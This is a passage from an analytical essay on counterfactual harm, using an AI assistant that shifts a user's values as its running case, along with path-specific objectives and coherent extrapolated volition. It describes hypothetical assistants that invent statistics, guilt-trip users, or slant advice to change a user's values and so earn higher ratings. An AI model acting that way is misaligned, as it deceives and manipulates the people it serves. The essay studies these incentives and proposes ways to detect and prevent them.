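| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so c is between 0 and 0.2. The share of people whose two scores differ is (0.3 + c) + c, or 0.3 + 2c. The assistant therefore changed between 30 and 70 per cent of people. It moved 30 per cent to +1 and nobody to −1 if c is 0, rising to 50 per cent to +1 and 20 per cent to −1 if c is 0.2.

If a share p of people end at +1 with the assistant and a share q without it, the share of people it changed is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If both shares are 0.5, the assistant may have changed anywhere from nobody to everybody. If both are 0.9, it changed at most 20 per cent of people, because anyone it changed is at −1 in one of the two lives, and only 10 per cent are at −1 in each.

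Since Ines is at +1, the chance that she would otherwise have been at −1 is (0.3 + c)/0.8, which is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. So the trial can't even show whether the assistant *probably* changed her.

Facts about her background could narrow this range a good deal. Suppose half the users come from inward-looking homes, where the assistant raises the chance of +1 from 0.1 to 0.7, and half come from outward-looking homes, where the chance is 0.9 either way. The overall figures are still 0.5 and 0.8. But for a user at +1 from an inward-looking home, the chance that the assistant changed her is at least 86 per cent. For one from an outward-looking home, it is at most 11 per cent. So Ines should start by asking the company for its results for people like her.

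### Can statisticians do without the other life?

No trial can measure c, because nobody lives both with and without the assistant. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) concluded that researchers don't need counterfactuals to estimate the likely effects of a possible intervention, and that using them can be misleading.

Someone deciding whether to take an aspirin for a headache needs to know how such headaches usually go with aspirin and without it. She can then choose the option with the better prospects. How her two possible responses are paired doesn't affect her decision. The pairing could mislead if, for example, a regulator banned any assistant that changes more than half of its users. This assistant would be legal if c were 0 and illegal if c were 0.2, although no experiment could distinguish the two cases.

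But Dawid's claim is about causes that someone might apply, so it covers Ines at 18, when she is deciding whether to install the assistant. At 40 she wants to know what caused something that has already happened, and she can't learn that from the two sets of odds.

Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical meaning as scientific laws. For example, if we know the voltage and current in a wire, we can use Ohm's law to calculate what the current would have been at twice the voltage. In Pearl's approach, a person's circumstances determine how she would respond to each option, so the probabilities of different circumstances give probabilities for pairs of responses, such as those in the table above.

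The bounds support Pearl to some extent. If the company claimed to have changed only a tenth of its users, the trial would prove it wrong. But Ohm's law gives one answer because the wire's resistance stays the same, and nobody has found anything so constant in how people come to care about strangers. Without such a constant, Pearl's approach can give Ines a range at best.

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) was still defending the approach without counterfactuals after more than 20 years, and regretted how little effect it had had. The approach seems to be enough for deciding whether to sell an assistant. But for one user's complaint, we have to find either a fact about the life she would otherwise have had or a complaint that doesn't depend on such a fact.

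### Harm and regret without a fact about the other life

On a popular account, an event harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe a problem that arises for this account when chance is involved. Ruth is driving through the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turns right, she will very probably find treasure, and if she turns left, a gang will very probably enslave her. She dies before she gets there. There is no fact about which way she would have turned, so on this account it is indeterminate whether her death harmed her.

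Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result for Ruth, but they worry that the problem spreads to almost every event. If physics involves chance, the closest worlds where a young woman survives an accident include a few where a freak quantum event leaves her in agony for life. Her death is then not determinately bad for her either, even if her life is good in nearly all the others.

Ignoring such freak cases causes a different problem. Suppose a drug nearly always kills people, but by a fluke it cures Ines. Taking it benefited her, because she would otherwise have stayed ill. But if she had not taken it, *not* taking it would have benefited her, because the drug would typically have killed her. It seems wrong that either choice would have benefited her. Pitcovski and Peet find no satisfactory solution, since the rival accounts of harm can't explain why it is bad to be deprived of something,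 as people are when they die.

Ines's case resembles Ruth's. If she had an even chance of either score without the assistant, the comparison is indeterminate even if no freak events occur.

She may still have reason to regret installing it. In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo argues that there are no hidden truths about what would have happened beyond those that ordinary facts settle. If there were, nobody could know them, so people often wouldn't know whether regret was fitting, yet in some cases they clearly do. For example, someone who turned down a free ticket with a 99 per cent chance of winning a fortune seems to have good reason for regret, even if the organisers then cancelled the draw. Her regret is fitting because she gave up that chance.

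The odds can also affect what the company ought to have done. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, distinguishes what there is most reason to do from what an omniscient, rational well-wisher would want you to do. Suppose that +1 would be a real loss for Ines, and that the company gives her the persuasive version but she ends up at −1 anyway. An omniscient well-wisher knows that she escaped the loss, that the plain version would have carried a 0.5 chance of it, and that there is no further fact about how her life would then have gone. The well-wisher would therefore be glad that the company gave her the persuasive version. Yet the company had most reason to give her the plain version, which had the better odds.

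### Is it wrong to worsen someone's odds?

Hájek (2024) gives a more extreme case in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, because they might not. A moral theory based only on what *would* happen therefore can't explain why connecting it would be so wrong. A defender of the theory can reply that he would expose billions of people to a risk of death. But being exposed to a risk of death is less bad than dying, so Hájek thinks this reply understates how wrong it would be.

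Courts face a similar question when a doctor's mistake lowers a patient's chance of recovery. Usually the patient has to show that proper treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the English case of *Hotson*, a boy fell from a tree, and a hospital missed his hip injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent damage. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full compensation, but in 1987 the House of Lords decided that he should get nothing for the lost chance.

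The doctrine of *loss of chance* treats the reduced chance as a loss in itself. The highest court in Massachusetts adopted it for medical cases in 2008, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*. A doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when, the jury found, the man had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. His family received 37.5 per cent of the full damages for his death.

If a court treated +1 as an injury, the usual rule would give Ines no clear answer, because the chance that the assistant changed her could be above or below 50 per cent. Under loss of chance, she could claim 30 per cent of the full amount, since her chance of avoiding +1 fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

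Paying 30 per cent of a full award to each user at +1 would not quite match the company's total effect. Of 1,000 users, we should expect 800 to be at +1, so the company would pay the equivalent of 240 full awards, but it raised the expected number at +1 by 300. To cover that, each of the 800 would have to receive 37.5 per cent, and some of the money would go to people who would have been at +1 anyway.

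It is a poor excuse for the company to say that it owes nothing because no particular user can show that she is worse off. If that excuse worked, anyone could escape blame for a harm by leaving it to chance who the victims were. In a paper on what we owe to "merely statistical people", Hare asks whether people who don't give to charity can take comfort in a thought like the company's.

A more serious difficulty is that Ines may be glad her values ended up at +1, whereas everyone agrees that the cancer patient's survival was the better outcome. Honest teaching can also shift the odds as much as lying can, so a change in the odds can't by itself make influence on someone's values wrong, and it also matters how the influence worked.

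### Judging how the assistant influenced her

If the transcripts show that the assistant invented statistics about refugees, or made Ines feel guilty whenever she disagreed, she has a complaint whatever her other score would have been. A salesman who lies to a customer wrongs her even if she would have bought the car anyway. Evidence of such wrongs is also easier to find than evidence about her hypothetical other life, because the conversations actually took place.

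In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to build this kind of rule into training, called *path-specific objectives*. Designers label parts of the situation "delicate" if the AI system should not use them to raise its score. For an assistant, these might include the user's values. The system then gets credit only for effects on its score that don't pass through the delicate parts.

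Suppose the assistant's score is Ines's rating of its advice, and her rating depends on how useful the advice is and how well it fits her values. Plain advice gets 5 points for usefulness. Slanted advice gets only 4, but it shifts her values in a way that adds 3 points to her rating. An assistant trained on her ratings will learn to give slanted advice, which gets 7 points. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the rating using the values she would have developed under a harmless default. Slanted advice then gets 4 points, less than the 5 for plain advice.

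The system also has no reason to cancel its side effects, because it gains nothing by moving her values in either direction. But it has no reason to avoid useful advice that happens to change them a great deal, so the method protects her only against changes the system would otherwise have had a reason to cause.

The calculation still involves a counterfactual, since it refers to the values Ines would have had under the default. The designers need a model to estimate those values. Small events could make that estimate unreliable over 22 years, but they have much less time to matter over a single conversation.

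Tests for manipulation in conversations also contain counterfactuals, though some are easier to overlook. We can ask whether the assistant told Ines something false without considering any other life she might have had, but we can't ask whether the lie changed her mind without doing so. Bypassing someone's reasoning is even harder to define. One suggestion, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in 2021, is to be suspicious of any method of persuasion that would have worked equally well for any message. This test depends on what would have happened if the message had been different. It can flag ordinary influences, since most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and nobody calls that brainwashing. It may also miss some manipulative messages that work only because of what they say.

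The instructions in *Who's in Charge?* for reading transcripts exempt changes of view that the user has thought through. To decide whether she has thought a change through, a reader needs some idea of whether she would have accepted a bad argument as readily as a good one.

So judging the process still relies on counterfactuals, but it replaces one about 22 years with many about a few minutes, which researchers can test much better. They could randomly assign people to two groups, have an assistant use the same technique to argue for opposite conclusions in each, and ask people what they think an hour later. This would show whether the technique works regardless of the merits of the argument, though not how one particular user would have responded.

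A more practical weakness is that an assistant can mislead without saying anything false or applying any pressure. It might mention every success of projects for strangers and only the failures of local ones. Each conversation could look acceptable, but the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would be a good reason to look for a pattern across them. The best evidence for Ines's complaint would be a large difference in the odds for people like her, together with a pattern of deception or pressure in her own conversations.

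### What she would want under better conditions

Some theories define what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew more and could think more clearly. These theories also seem to need a single answer about a life she never lives.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed that a superintelligent AI system should start from a much more ambitious version of this idea. The system would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

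Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in the result *spread*. For example, you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. That could be because of quantum randomness, a fact nobody knows, or a calculation too difficult to carry out. He distinguishes spread from *muddle*, which is when a person's wishes contradict each other, and from *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

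The system could look for a missing fact, but if the spread comes from objective chance, it has to decide what to do with several possible answers.

Better conditions can reduce the spread of a distribution. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. Better conditions can also increase the spread, because one undecided question about what kind of person to be may affect many later choices.

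Carlsmith worries that idealised versions of the same person could end up with very different values because they learned the same things in different orders.

A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose Ines considers ten arguments for each side, alternating between them. An argument moves her by 1 point if she is undecided or already leans its way, but only by 0.5 if she leans the other way. If she begins with an argument for giving strangers equal weight, she moves to 1, then back to 0.5, then to 1.5, and so on. After all 20 arguments she is at 5 in favour of strangers. If she begins with the other side, she ends up equally far in the opposite direction. She hears the same arguments in both cases, so if a coin toss decides which side goes first, it also decides what the idealised Ines wants.

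One could make fairness part of the ideal, since a perfectly fair thinker would not discount arguments in this way. But Carlsmith argues that the ideal has to begin with an actual person, who has many such habits and no complete plan for correcting them. If we ask her how she would like to correct them, her answer might depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast.

Most routes may lead to the same values. Ordinary adults' answers tend to return to a baseline, but this doesn't show what would happen to people with far more knowledge and time to think. Even if the values differ, they may have a lot in common. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks.

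### Acting when the versions disagree

Suppose Ines has set aside money for good causes and asks an AI system to spend it as she would want if she had thought about it properly. The system simulates 100 versions of her thinking it over. The versions start out the same and diverge only because of chance and small events. Sixty end up at +1 and forty at −1.

The system could act only on what they would all want, which includes protecting the money from fraud and avoiding corrupt organisations, and leave the rest undecided. This is close to Yudkowsky's first proposal, that the system should leave options open when the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. The system should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky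 thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. When the spread becomes too large, an early version of the system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Chance can easily break strict unanimity. Suppose that each version independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching some bizarre conclusion. The chance that none of them does is about 37 per cent in a group of 1,000 versions, and about 0.005 per cent in a group of 10,000. So the more of Ines's possible lives the system explores, the less it may do for her. A threshold such as 95 per cent avoids this, but someone has to choose it. Waiting can also do harm if the people she would have helped need the money now.

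Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules before finishing the essay. If the system had to compromise on everything from the start, people might never agree on how to replace the compromise with something better. The essay therefore treats the rules as suggestions for how a good world might run, which may or may not belong in the system's initial design.

Alternatively, the system could give each version a weight. Suppose versions at +1 and −1 rate three uses of the money from 0 to 10. The last two columns give the average rating if 60 or 80 per cent of the versions are at +1.

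| Use of the money | Rating at +1 | Rating at −1 | 60 per cent at +1 | 80 per cent at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to strangers | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Half to each | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All to her community | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With 60 per cent at +1, splitting the money is best, and the decision doesn't have to wait for the versions to agree. The method requires ratings that mean the same thing to different versions of her, which may be hard to achieve. It is also unclear why more common versions should count for more. If 60 of the 100 versions happened to begin with an argument for strangers, the 60 per cent reflects the order of the arguments rather than their quality.

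The weights are also easy to manipulate. If the system can arrange for 80 per cent of the versions to begin with an argument for strangers, it can justify giving strangers everything. So it should not control anything that affects the weights, including the order of the arguments and the assistant Ines used while her views were forming.

The remaining option is to let Ines choose. The system could show her what the different versions concluded and why, and then do what she decides. This fits Carlsmith's view that our hypothetical selves are at most advisers. Carlsmith thinks a person could reject her idealised self's values even if every route led to that same self, and that deciding whom to listen to is part of how she makes herself who she is.

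Her actual choice settles something the simulations could not, because it creates a fact about what she decided, even if there was no earlier fact about what she would want. Her choice may also depend on small events. If she would choose differently after a bad night's sleep, it may seem no better than picking one of the 100 versions at random. But people's ordinary decisions often depend on small events too, and we still respect them as their own.

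Her choice deserves less weight if the system steered her towards it. The system would have to describe both sides honestly, and it should probably vary which side it presents first. The tests for deception and pressure therefore matter as much here as they did for her complaint.

Letting Ines choose seems best when she is available and the decision can wait. In the meantime, we can still use what the versions share to rule things out. Weighting makes most sense when someone has to act and can't ask her, for example if she is unconscious in hospital and the money will go back to the bank on Friday unless somebody spends it.
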